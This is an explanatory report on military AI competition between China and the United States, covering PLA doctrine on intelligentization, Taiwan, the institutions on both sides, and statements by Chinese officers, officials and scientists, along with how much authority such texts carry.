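# Military AI competition between China and the United States

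## What is military AI, and why do China and the United States compete over it?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as spotting a ship in a satellite image or choosing a route for a supply convoy. Some of it runs inside weapons, and some on ordinary computers in headquarters and depots. China and the United States have the world's two largest military budgets, and both are trying to bring AI into every part of their forces. Each plans for a possible war against the other, and officials on both sides expect AI to change how such a war would go. Neither government wants the other to adopt it first.

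### What armed forces use AI for

Drones, satellites and radars produce far more pictures and signals than human analysts can examine, so reading sensor data is an obvious use for AI. The American platform for this is the Maven Smart System. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs AI programmes for the US defence department (the Pentagon), Maven combines data from different sensors and detects objects in real time. An analyst who once searched hours of drone video for a missile launcher can instead check the places the software has marked.

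A decision-support system sorts information and proposes options or targets, and a person then decides. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, gives a Chinese example from a 2023 news report, which showed the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, testing an AI system that helps artillery crews with targeting. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the United States used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran.

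A vehicle's autonomy is harder to judge from the outside. A drone has no crew on board, but a remote pilot may control its every move. An autonomous weapon, at the other end of the scale, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, though states dispute the exact definition. The Chinese FH-97A, which Stokes described as an autonomous aircraft that flies in a team with a crewed one, falls somewhere in between. When China paraded new drones in Beijing in September 2025, the state broadcaster's announcers called them AI-enabled. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Desmarais in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* that this left open whether the drones could choose their own targets or only navigate by themselves.

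In cyber operations, AI can help an attacker break into or disrupt the networks through which an enemy commands its forces. The enemy's own AI is also a new target. For instance, an intruder can add false examples to a recognition model's training data, causing the model to misidentify what its cameras show.

The last use is office work, which reaches the most people. GenAI.mil is a Pentagon service that offers commercial chatbot models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, intends the service for all three million of its civilian and military staff. Bresnick said PLA purchasing notices show a similar interest in language models, for both back-office tasks and decision support. The same model can draft a travel form or summarise intelligence for a commander, which is one reason outsiders find it hard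 to count "military AI" the way they count missiles.

### What makes a change in warfare a revolution

Much of the urgency comes from an older idea, the revolution in military affairs. *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), written for the Pentagon in 1992, set out the standard definition. Such a revolution happens when new technology goes into military systems, armed forces work out new ways of fighting with those systems and reorganise to do so, and the combination changes the character of war. Technology alone is not enough. France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, aircraft and radios in 1939, but Germany had adapted its operations and organisation best, and it dominated land warfare until 1942. That revolution took about twenty years, but Krepinevich held that the size of the change made it revolutionary, not its speed.

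From the mid-1970s, Soviet theorists wrote about a system for precision strike called a "reconnaissance-strike complex" (Watts, 2011, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*). This system linked a wide-area sensor (such as an airborne radar that follows moving vehicles), a computerised command post and missiles with guided warheads. The radar finds a tank column far behind the front, the command post assigns a missile, and the warheads steer themselves to the tanks. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted in 1984 that such systems would increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons at least tenfold and bring their effectiveness closer to that of weapons of mass destruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* credits Ogarkov with inventing the phrase "revolution in military affairs" in 1982, though the discussion Watts describes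 had begun several years earlier.

The United States was building the weapons, but Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled in a foreword to Krepinevich's study that his office took the theory from Soviet writings. His staff noticed how much the American programmes worried Soviet officers and concluded that it would be useful to worry them more through further investment. Even in this first case, the United States chose its technology partly for its psychological effect on the Soviet Union.

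China learned the lesson from television and intelligence reports in early 1991, when a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks. *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel, 2018) reports that within days of the ceasefire the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, ordered an army-wide study of the war. "We really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment," its chairman Jiang Zemin said that June. In January 1993 the CMC adopted a new strategy of preparing the PLA for local wars under "high-technology conditions" (Fravel, 2018).

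Chinese leaders considered their regional surroundings in 1993 the safest since 1949, so a threat on the border doesn't easily explain the timing. Fravel argues that China changes its strategy when other countries' wars reveal a new way of fighting, provided that the party leadership is united enough to let the generals act. He argues that disunity in the leadership after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 delayed the new strategy. He drew the argument from only three major changes of strategy, but the speeches and memoirs he cites for 1993 repeatedly give the Gulf War as the reason. An American demonstration of what AI can do in battle might well have a similar effect.

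It is still unclear whether AI amounts to another such revolution. PLA Daily's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026), published in the PLA's newspaper on 17 November, treats a "military revolution" as already under way and deepening. In early 2024, Stokes was more cautious. He expected mostly narrow, incremental changes in the near and medium term and thought that some later ones could be revolutionary. AI models have improved greatly since then, but better models meet only the technological part of Krepinevich's definition, which also requires an army to reorganise around them.

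### How the PLA expects to fight

The PLA describes its modernisation in three stages. In Stokes's summary, mechanization means fielding modern vehicles, ships and aircraft; informatization means linking them through networks; and intelligentization means adding AI and other new technologies, such as big data and quantum computing. For example, mechanization supplies a tank, informatization puts it on a shared digital map, and intelligentization would add software that suggests which target it should engage and which other unit should help. The stages once looked like a sequence, but in 2020 the party leadership told the PLA to accelerate all three together by 2027. China also aims to have basically completed its military modernisation by 2035 and to have a "world-class" force by 2049.

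These stages serve a particular theory of how to win. Engstrom (2018), in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, the main Western study of the subject, found that PLA authors no longer think of war as a contest between armies, or even between weapons. They think of it as a contest between "operational systems", each with five parts: command, firepower, information warfare, reconnaissance and support. A force wins by paralysing the other side's system, after which the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist". PLA texts name four kinds of target:

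- the flow of information through the enemy's system;
- its essential capabilities, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower;
- the physical network that joins those capabilities together;
- the timing and tempo of its operations.

For example, an American carrier group in the western Pacific depends on satellites to find targets, data links to share them, and supply vessels for fuel. An opponent who jams the links and sinks the supply vessels may not need to attack the carrier itself.

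Engstrom warned that many of the systems in these texts were aspirations that the PLA had not yet fielded. The theory has kept developing, however. Since 2021, PLA authors have written of "multi-domain precision warfare" as their core operational concept, according to the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The concept relies on big data and AI to find weak points in the American system quickly. Stokes explained that these weak points shift during a battle, and only computers can process enough information in time to find them.

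Both militaries explain the value of speed with the same American model, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd developed. A fighter pilot sees the opponent, works out what the situation means, chooses a move and makes it, then starts again. Whoever completes the cycle faster forces the slower side to respond to a situation that has already changed. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a China Military Online article from November 2026, Sheng Fei and two co-authors proposed embedding AI in the loop to speed up decisions. They expect humans to move from approving each step ("in the loop") to supervising ("on the loop"), and perhaps eventually out of the loop altogether. Once machines can observe and orient in seconds, human approval becomes the slowest step. Sheng and the co-authors also saw the danger in this and insisted that humans must keep final control.

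### Why Taiwan matters

Taiwan is a specific military focus of this competition. The Chinese government claims the self-governing island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and has left open whether it would fight to defend it. When Jiang introduced the 1993 strategy, he called preventing Taiwan's independence the "focal point" of military struggle. Teaching slides by Wuthnow of the US National Defense University still list Taiwan and the United States as the main opponent in the 2014 and 2019 versions of the strategy.

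The date most often linked to this is 2027. The Department of War wrote in its annual report that China expects its forces to be capable of winning a war over Taiwan by the end of that year, and Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, read the document as describing a "relentless" Taiwan-focused deadline. This is an American interpretation, since China's published goal for 2027 is to accelerate the three stages and does not mention Taiwan. The Department of War also acknowledged that China has kept the main requirements secret. Even if China does aim to be ready by 2027, that does not mean it plans to attack then.

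Geography makes AI useful to both sides in such a war. American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific, and the PLA would try to find and hit them on the way. The Department of War estimated that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland and counted more than 500 Chinese satellites able to collect intelligence. AI can help the PLA find a few dozen moving ships in that much imagery, and it can help American forces hide them. Each government says it is preparing to deter the other but sees the other's preparations as a threat, a pattern scholars call the security dilemma.

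### The institutions on both sides

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. Xi Jinping chairs the CMC and has heavily purged its senior ranks. In October 2026, the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including Zhang Youxia, a former CMC vice chairman. Morris, M’Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, noted that the removals deprived the PLA of much operational experience just before 2027.

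Three bodies under the CMC matter most for AI. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission steers defence research. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi led it when he forecast that AI would transform warfare. The Academy of Military Science develops the PLA's theory and doctrine. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, trains technical officers and builds hardware such as the Tianhe supercomputers. Сизов reported that in 2026 scholars from the university and the PLA's Army Engineering University jointly proposed using algorithms to help commanders process information and draw up plans.

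In the United States, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has coordinated the Pentagon's AI work since 2022. It supports seven "Pace-Setting Projects" under the January 2026 strategy, which calls military AI a race. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Private companies supply the most capable models. China's policy of military-civil fusion is also meant to draw on civilian firms and universities, although Stokes found its scope unclear in practice.

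### Timeline, 2014–2026

- **November 2014:** US defence secretary Chuck Hagel announces the Defense Innovation Initiative.
- **January 2016:** China reorganises the CMC and creates its Science and Technology Commission.
- **April 2017:** The Pentagon launches Project Maven.
- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes its national AI development plan.
- **July 2019:** A Chinese defence white paper places intelligent warfare "on the horizon".
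- **October 2020:** The Communist Party's Central Committee announces the 2027 military goal.
- **February 2022:** The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office begins work.
- **October 2022:** Xi calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".
- **August 2023:** The Pentagon announces the Replicator drone programme.
- **April 2024:** China dissolves the PLA's Strategic Support Force.
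- **November 2024:** Xi and US president Joe Biden affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **September 2025:** The PLA parades new drones in Beijing.
- **January 2026:** The Department of War issues its AI strategy.
- **July 2026:** Xi tells the Politburo that the PLA should build an "intelligent military system", as reported by Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*.
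- **October 2026:** The Central Committee confirms the expulsion of 16 senior officers.
- **21 November 2026:** The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ends.

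## What have Chinese military and science leaders said about AI and war?

### Liu Guozhi's forecast

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi made one of the boldest Chinese forecasts about AI and war, and it carried weight because he led the CMC's Science and Technology Commission from January 2016 to 2021. He was a microwave specialist who had worked at the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology. In March 2017 he was also a delegate to China's legislature, which was holding its annual session. In a June 2017 article for the Strategy Bridge, Kania credits PLA Daily with publishing his remarks on 7 March, under a headline about AI speeding up military transformation. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), her longer study that November, credits the PLA's website, China Military Online.

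Liu said that the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution" and was "entering the era of intelligentization". He expected AI to change how the PLA plans and composes its units, how it fights, what equipment it uses and how it generates combat power, which is the PLA's term for turning people, machines and training into an ability to fight. An air force, for example, spends years training each pilot. If software could fly some of its aircraft, the air force could copy one trained program into all of them in an afternoon, and aircraft would become scarcer than pilots. Liu warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted" and thought these changes would end in a "profound military revolution".

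The Chinese term Liu used, *junshi geming*, can mean either "military revolution" or "revolution in military affairs", and Kania notes that the PLA does not distinguish sharply between them. Liu was therefore putting AI in the same class as the precision weapons that had alarmed Chinese leaders in 1991. He was more moderate about machines replacing people, and expected the highest form of future intelligence to combine the two.

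In the same remarks, Liu urged China to seize the chance for *wandao chaoche*, "overtaking on the curve". Kania translated this as changing paradigms and explained the driving image in a note. The faster car stays in front on a straight road, but a bend forces everyone to slow down, and a driver who cuts in tightly can pass. Here the United States has the faster car and AI is the bend. PLA Daily had already used the phrase in a June 2016 article on how to overtake on the curve in defence technology.

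### Does military history support him?

Liu spoke in slogans, but an argument lies behind them:

1. AI will change what makes an armed force powerful.
2. The leading armed forces have money, careers and habits tied up in their present systems, so they will adapt slowly.
3. Those who adapt early will gain an advantage that others cannot easily remove.
4. China must therefore move now.

Liu stated the claim about military power outright. The idea that leaders are slow comes from the image of the curve, and the idea that the advantage lasts comes from his warning about being disrupted. Other officers made similar arguments. In June 2017 He Lei, vice president of the Academy of Military Science, wrote in the party newspaper Study Times about seizing "the initiative in future warfare".

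New weapons have certainly changed the balance of power before. The chariot dominated warfare in Eurasia in the second millennium BC, an example from Hudson Institute's *Can China Build a World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence?*. It is less clear that AI is a new basis for power and not an improvement to the existing one. Two civilian scholars in Beijing, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), took the second view in the journal 国际政治研究 (*International Politics Studies*). They described the AI of the time as a tool for processing data by explicit rules, and examined its effects at three levels:

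- Single units become more capable, and uncrewed ones become cheaper.
- Forces can fight as loose networks without a fixed centre, which makes them more flexible and harder to destroy.
- The observe-orient-decide-act loop runs faster.

Jia and Wang concluded that war was moving towards "informatized" war with intelligent units, rather than a new kind of war. If they are right, China cannot use AI to skip the stage at which the United States leads, because AI would be added to that stage's satellites, data links and sensors and would depend on them. Their description of AI predates today's language models and is outdated, but their point about dependence has held up better, since even an excellent model cannot find a ship that no sensor has detected.

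Germany and France between the world wars are a good example of how leading powers adapt slowly. The Treaty of Versailles had taken away Germany's tanks and most of its army, so when it rearmed in the 1930s it had few old systems to protect. France had won in 1918 and kept much of the method that had worked. But leading powers have also started military revolutions themselves. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made Britain's own large fleet obsolete, and Britain still outbuilt Germany in the naval race that followed. The case closest to Liu's own is precision strike, where the Soviet Union had the better theory as the challenger, but the United States, which was already ahead, got the benefit.

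Liu's claim that early movers keep their advantage has the weakest historical support. Britain used tanks first, in 1916, and lost a campaign to German tanks in 1940. Germany's lead in armoured warfare lasted about three years, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four. Precision strike does support Liu's claim, because the PLA failed to keep pace with the information revolution of the 1990s and was still trying to close the gap when he spoke.

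One explanation for the difference is that an innovation spreads slowly when it is expensive and requires armed forces to reorganise, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). A rival can copy a guided bomb fairly soon, but the satellites, aircraft and trained staffs behind it take decades. Anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can run them, so a lead based on a better model may not last long, but useful combat data and a command staff that knows when to trust the software are much harder to copy.

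The argument also has an internal tension. If leading in one revolution makes an army slow in the next, then no advantage lasts, and a China that took the lead in this revolution would be slow in the one after it. "Move now" could mean experimenting and reorganising early, which the history supports, or buying in bulk early, which has sometimes ended badly. The Soviet Union built thousands of tanks in the early and middle 1930s, and by 1941 most of its tank force was outdated. AI models become outdated faster than tanks, so the risk of buying too soon is probably greater.

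### AlphaGo and the battlefield "singularity"

Liu joined a discussion that had been going on in the PLA for some time. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, had been writing about intelligentized warfare since the early 2000s. On 28 January 2016, PLA Daily published his article announcing the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution. Kania cites it as evidence of how closely PLA researchers followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy for using AI, robotics and related technologies to preserve the American lead.

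Six weeks later, in March 2016, the subject reached a much larger audience when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. The PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but Kania found that its early thinking about AI had been "deeply informed not by war but rather by a game". The match led to several high-level seminars. The journal *China Military Science* published a summary of one on 2 April 2016. That seminar covered the match and the use of AI in military command, and its participants came from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. One of the worries Kania traces to the summary is a new "generational gap" between Chinese and American forces.

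AlphaGo's skill at Go impressed officers because strong players rely on judgement. The game has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, and players often cannot explain why a move feels right. AlphaGo learned from human games and from games against itself to estimate the value of a position, and used those estimates to decide which lines of play to examine. Many officers think command relies on similar judgement. Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao wrote in PLA Daily in June 2017 that the board was like the battlefield and the player like the commander. Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, had asked that January whether AI would command future wars.

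Go resembles war less than the comparison suggests. Go players see the whole board, take turns, follow fixed rules and can count the score at the end. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, through reports that the enemy is trying to falsify. AlphaGo could also practice on millions of games, far more than the number of wars any military could learn from. Militaries can train programs in simulations instead, and Kania noted that simulation appeals to the PLA because its forces lack combat experience. But a program trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes, and an army that has not fought recently has little experience to help correct them.

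Some PLA writers saw limits to AI in 2017. A week after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie that May, the PLA strategist Zhu Qichao published *AI and the next revolution in military defense* in China Daily (Zhu 2017). He expected AI to "occupy center stage" in the next technological revolution, but also asked how to handle the dangers of its misuse in defence. That September, Li Renbo and Huang Jin published what they called "cool thinking" on the AI craze, warning that AI was not all-powerful and that the PLA should choose applications according to military need.

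On 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, China Military Online published an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College on how AI would change the rules of war. Chen predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to follow. He reasoned that each side would hand more decisions to machines in order to act before the other, until a commander who insisted on approving every action would lose to one who did not. He expected machines to do most of the fighting, while people would plan, administer and command.

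Parts of war already work like this. Ship-borne missile defences are highly automated because an incoming missile leaves no time for discussion. Other parts are slowed by physical distance. An invasion fleet needs hours to cross the Taiwan Strait, however quickly its staff make decisions, so humans have time to decide whether to send it. The singularity is therefore more plausible for a drone fight over a beach than for a whole campaign.

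Chen was also just one academic at a command college. Kania made his idea widely known abroad by taking the title of her study from it, but she thought the PLA was unlikely to reach a consensus on removing humans from the loop. PLA commanders prefer to keep decisions at high levels and sometimes bypass the ranks below them to direct small units themselves. Kania noted that a general who distrusts his junior officers may welcome software that replaces them, or may be just as unwilling to hand authority to software. PLA Daily has since insisted that humans remain in command.

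The most authoritative of the 2016 texts came from the CMC's Joint Staff Department. In an August article in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, the department called on the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. The article appeared five months after the Go match, but the department presented it as a study of Xi Jinping's remarks during a visit to the CMC's joint command centre, so the match was not the only source of the push for better command systems.

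### Xi Jinping and the official texts

In August 2014, before AlphaGo existed, Xi urged the PLA to "vigorously advance military innovation" and close the gap with the United States as quickly as possible. Two months earlier he had drawn attention to AI and robotics, but he was talking about the economy.

AI became national policy in 2017. In March, Premier Li Keqiang included it in the government's annual work report for the first time. In July, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the "premier global AI innovation center" by 2030, with an AI industry worth one trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Most of the plan concerns research, industry and education, and the military part is short. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", a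 term that Kania takes to cover planning, war-gaming and simulation. It also told research institutes, universities, companies and military units to set up regular channels for sharing their work.

That October, Xi used his report to the 19th Party Congress, the party's most important document, to tell the PLA to "speed up development of intelligent military", in the awkward official translation. The instruction was only a few words in a very long speech, but it had a force that Liu's forecast lacked, because a congress report sets the party's line for five years and officials throughout the system must then show how they are carrying it out.

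In October 2018 the Xiangshan Forum, China's main international defence conference, put AI and the changing form of war on its agenda for the first time. More than 500 delegates attended, from 67 countries and seven international organisations. Yang Yi, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, told the news site 环球网 (2018) that military use of AI was an unstoppable trend. She also said that AI would redefine strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. She thought this stability had come to depend on cyber, space and intelligent weapons as well as nuclear forces. Jia and Wang disagreed with this too, arguing that AI would strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence but leave stability based on nuclear weapons intact.

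The government's defence white paper of July 2019 was more restrained than Liu. It said that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". It also admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and faced the risk of technological surprise and a widening technological generation gap, which made the fear behind the 2016 seminars an official position.

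The 2020 revision of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook for senior officers, treats intelligentized warfare as the direction in which informatized warfare is developing. The textbook shows what the PLA teaches its future commanders, but it has less authority than an order from the CMC or a report by Xi.

Military scholars were meanwhile developing a standard list of the ways AI would change war. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* summarises two views. Shi Haiming, an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology, described AI as a group of technologies that would upgrade the entire military chain. An expert writing in Study Times predicted changes in the theory, forms, operations, forces and organisation of war and urged China to grasp the opportunity. This list closely resembles Liu's four areas of change and is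 no easier to test. Such a broad prediction does little to help a planner choose between a swarm of drones and a better logistics program.

Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress on 16 October 2022 was more specific than his statement in 2017, which had named a general quality for the armed forces to acquire. He called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" and told the PLA to study the characteristics of informatized and intelligent warfare together. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), by a Japanese colonel, describes intelligentization as the focus of China's military reforms in recent years. Its title shows that not all foreign officers take the PLA's expectations at face value.

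The party's Central Committee kept this emphasis in October 2025, in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It called for faster building of unmanned and intelligent forces and the means to counter them. Adding countermeasures makes sense for a military that expects to face American drones as well as send its own. By July 2026, Xi was speaking of the whole organisation when he told the Politburo that the PLA should build an "intelligent military system".

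### What the scientists said

Chinese scientists have used much of the same language, but usually without discussing war. In 2018, Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, lectured the legislature's standing committee on the innovative development of AI and its effects on society. The lecture is translated in Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

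Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made the strongest statement about rivalry. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Huawei partner on the US government's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. On 24 February 2025, he wrote in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, that AI was "a strategic high ground in great power competition" (translated in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*). He argued that whoever takes the lead will have more "discourse power", meaning influence over what other countries discuss and which rules they accept.

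In the full Chinese text, which the website Laoyaoba reprinted, Gao wrote about factories, hospitals, schools, traffic and computing power, and did not discuss the armed forces. He placed China in the first rank of AI powers but saw serious weaknesses in theory, computing resources and talent. Looking further ahead, he predicted that whoever first achieved a breakthrough in "strong" AI would control future development. Gao was applying Liu's claim about early movers to the whole economy, and he offered no more evidence for it than Liu had.

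People's Daily published Gao's article in a series on studying Xi's thought, and Gao began by quoting Xi's statement that AI is a strategic question for China. A scientist writing there is explaining the leadership's position to party members, so the article is good evidence of that position but weaker evidence of what Gao would tell colleagues about how AI is likely to develop.

Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has gone furthest in comparing AI with a weapons programme. He left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020 and sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. In 2023 he proposed that China give general AI, or AI that can handle the full range of human tasks, the priority it once gave "Two Bombs, One Satellite". This Mao-era programme produced China's nuclear weapons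 and missiles and put its first satellite into orbit in 1970. Chinese readers know it as the story of a poor country that gathered its best scientists, many of them trained abroad, and succeeded at something foreigners thought it could not do.

As a model for policy, the comparison suggests that the state should choose a goal, concentrate people and money on it, and accept that other projects will get less. It fits general AI imperfectly, because a bomb either explodes or does not, while researchers still disagree about what would count as general AI. Zhu also may not have meant that AI should be a weapon. In March 2024 he called general AI the commanding height of global technology competition and said that the key to winning was talent, as 张 (2025) recalled in Science and Technology Daily. When he returned to the political meetings in 2025, he was still talking about how to train more people.

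Industrial officials have also adopted the language of competition. Yu Xiaohui (2026), president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, wrote in Qiushi in May about the frontier of AI and the competition around it. Like Gao, he opened with Xi's statement that AI is a strategic question. Officials and scientists in China now apply "commanding heights", an old military metaphor, to chips, models and schools, so a computer scientist who uses the phrase in a speech is not necessarily talking about war.

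### What changed between 2017 and 2026

The technology that Chinese officers write about has changed most. In 2016 their example was a program that could play one game. On 21 January 2025 PLA Daily published an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and war, translated as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Its second author, Hu Xiaofeng, was already researching AI as a visiting scholar at the University of California around 1987 to 1990. He became a major general and a specialist in war-gaming at the National Defense University, and lectured in 2016 on the challenge AI posed to command systems. The translator's introduction notes that two months before the article, a US congressional commission had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

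Chinese spokesmen have also become more openly critical of American military AI. In 2016 PLA writers studied the Pentagon's plans mainly to learn from them and catch up. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, cited American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran when he warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies.

Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, Liu's successor at the Science and Technology Commission, was among those expelled from the party in October 2026. Nothing public connects his expulsion with AI policy, but the commission lost a leader while Xi was asking for faster results.

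Much of the vocabulary has hardly changed. The State Council wrote in 2017 that AI had become "a new focal point of international competition", and Gao repeated the sentence almost word for word in 2025. The fear of a generational gap has also lasted. Two Taiwanese analysts, Chai and Hsieh (2024), described intelligentization as a "window of opportunity" for China to close that gap. They judged that American technology restrictions and other obstacles would keep China behind in military AI in the short term, but that the PLA could partly compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or combining existing equipment in new ways.

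Chai and Hsieh also wrote that China might later change its military strategy from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. A new strategy would direct training, organisation and purchases across the PLA, as the one the CMC adopted in 1993 did.

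## How far do these statements show what China will do?

Chinese statements about AI and war are good evidence of what the party leadership wants and what it tells officers to study. They are weaker evidence of what the PLA can do now, and weaker still of how it would act in a war. A text's value as evidence depends mostly on who approved it and whom it binds.

### Which texts carry authority

Orders and regulations from the CMC bind every unit in the PLA, but outsiders rarely see them. In November 2020 the CMC issued trial guidelines for joint operations, in which the army, navy, air force and rocket force fight together. The CMC gave the rapid development of intelligent and unmanned weapons as one reason for issuing them. According to *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026), the PLA has never released the full text. Foreign scholars therefore cannot read in full the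 document that is probably most relevant to how the PLA would use AI in a campaign.

Xi's speeches and the party congress reports are public and authoritative but very general. A commander could respond to Xi's 2022 call for "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" by buying reconnaissance drones or by training a model to plan missile strikes, and an opponent would worry much more about the second.

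Textbooks have more detail but do not bind anyone, and Morris calls them "guideposts, not predictions". He considers the Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* the most authoritative available and thinks the 2020 edition mostly repeats earlier ideas. The only authoritative textbook on how the PLA would conduct a campaign dates from 2006, long before Xi told the PLA to adopt AI.

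PLA Daily is less authoritative than the textbooks. It is the CMC's newspaper, and its editors check articles against party and military positions. An editorial published in the newspaper's name carries more weight than a signed article on its theory pages, where officers and scholars try out ideas. Academic journals allow more technical detail and more open disagreement.

The least authoritative statements are books and articles in which officers speak only for themselves. The most famous is *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), by the PLA officers Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui. So many foreign readers took it for official strategy that the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published a correction, *Unrestricted Warfare is Not China's Master Plan*.

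The title page of a PLA book often shows how authoritative the book is. According to Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, an authoritative book usually has a chief editor and an editorial committee because several PLA departments have agreed on its contents. A book with one or two named authors has probably not gone through that process. Mattis also warns that PLA writers often fail to distinguish the weapons and doctrine they have from the ones they want.

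The 2025 PLA Daily article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is informed military opinion. Rong and Hu, who wrote it, both work at the National Defense University's college for joint operations, and the editors gave it a full page in a long-running column on intelligentized warfare. But much of the article consists of questions, such as whether humans could give a machine the authority to fire, and the translator found no visible follow-up. The article shows that senior PLA scholars were thinking about AGI in January 2025, but it doesn't show that the PLA had a plan for it.

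Foreign reports often drop these distinctions. In July 2025 PLA Daily published an article by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang, who warned that large-scale use of humanoid fighting robots could lead to "indiscriminate killings" and recommended ethical and legal research. Dang's *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters* named the three writers and noted that the newspaper had not given their affiliations. Within days, Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025) presented their recommendation as a demand by the Chinese government.

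Soon after the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, PLA Daily published an article urging researchers to move humanoid robots from laboratories to military training grounds faster, according to midian182's *Humanoid robots are being prepared for combat*, which drew on a Reuters report. The contrast with the first article is more likely to mean that the editors printed two different views than that China reversed its policy in a year.

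Better sources would make such mistakes rarer, but China has been restricting access to them. Rules from February 2025 ban anyone from posting undisclosed information about weapons tests, drills or military units online, and *China Military Science*, the journal that summarised the 2016 seminar on AlphaGo, no longer appears to be open to the public. Morris expects the US government to make worst-case assumptions where it lacks information. He has watched colleagues playing China in war games propose pre-emptive nuclear strikes on American targets, which contradicts both the PLA's textbooks and China's past conduct.

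### How PLA Daily writes about human command

Counting thousands of articles avoids relying too heavily on any one of them. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, picked out about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, then sorted them with combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, with wording such as "the commander decides".

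The number of articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and the number that affirmed the human commander's final authority rose from 45 to 153. These figures support Lim's conclusion that growing enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message about human command, but they show little change in emphasis. Articles that discussed both AI and command roughly tripled over the same period, so affirmations of human authority grew only slightly faster than discussion of the subject. Even in 2025, only about 6 per cent of the articles on AI affirmed the commander's final authority.

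The usual argument in these articles is that only a person can bear responsibility for decisions in war. Appeals to the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered appeals to party control by well over 20 to one. Lim cautions against reading much into this ratio, because PLA officers do not treat professional duty and party control as separate.

Keyword counts show how often writers use a phrase, and they leave out a good deal:

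- They cannot show what officers privately believe. Lim treats the articles as evidence of a position that the PLA has repeatedly authorised, whether or not anyone holds it sincerely.
- They can miss context. A search for "human-in-the-loop" may not distinguish a writer who recommends it from one who is describing American policy.
- They give a major editorial and a minor training report the same weight.
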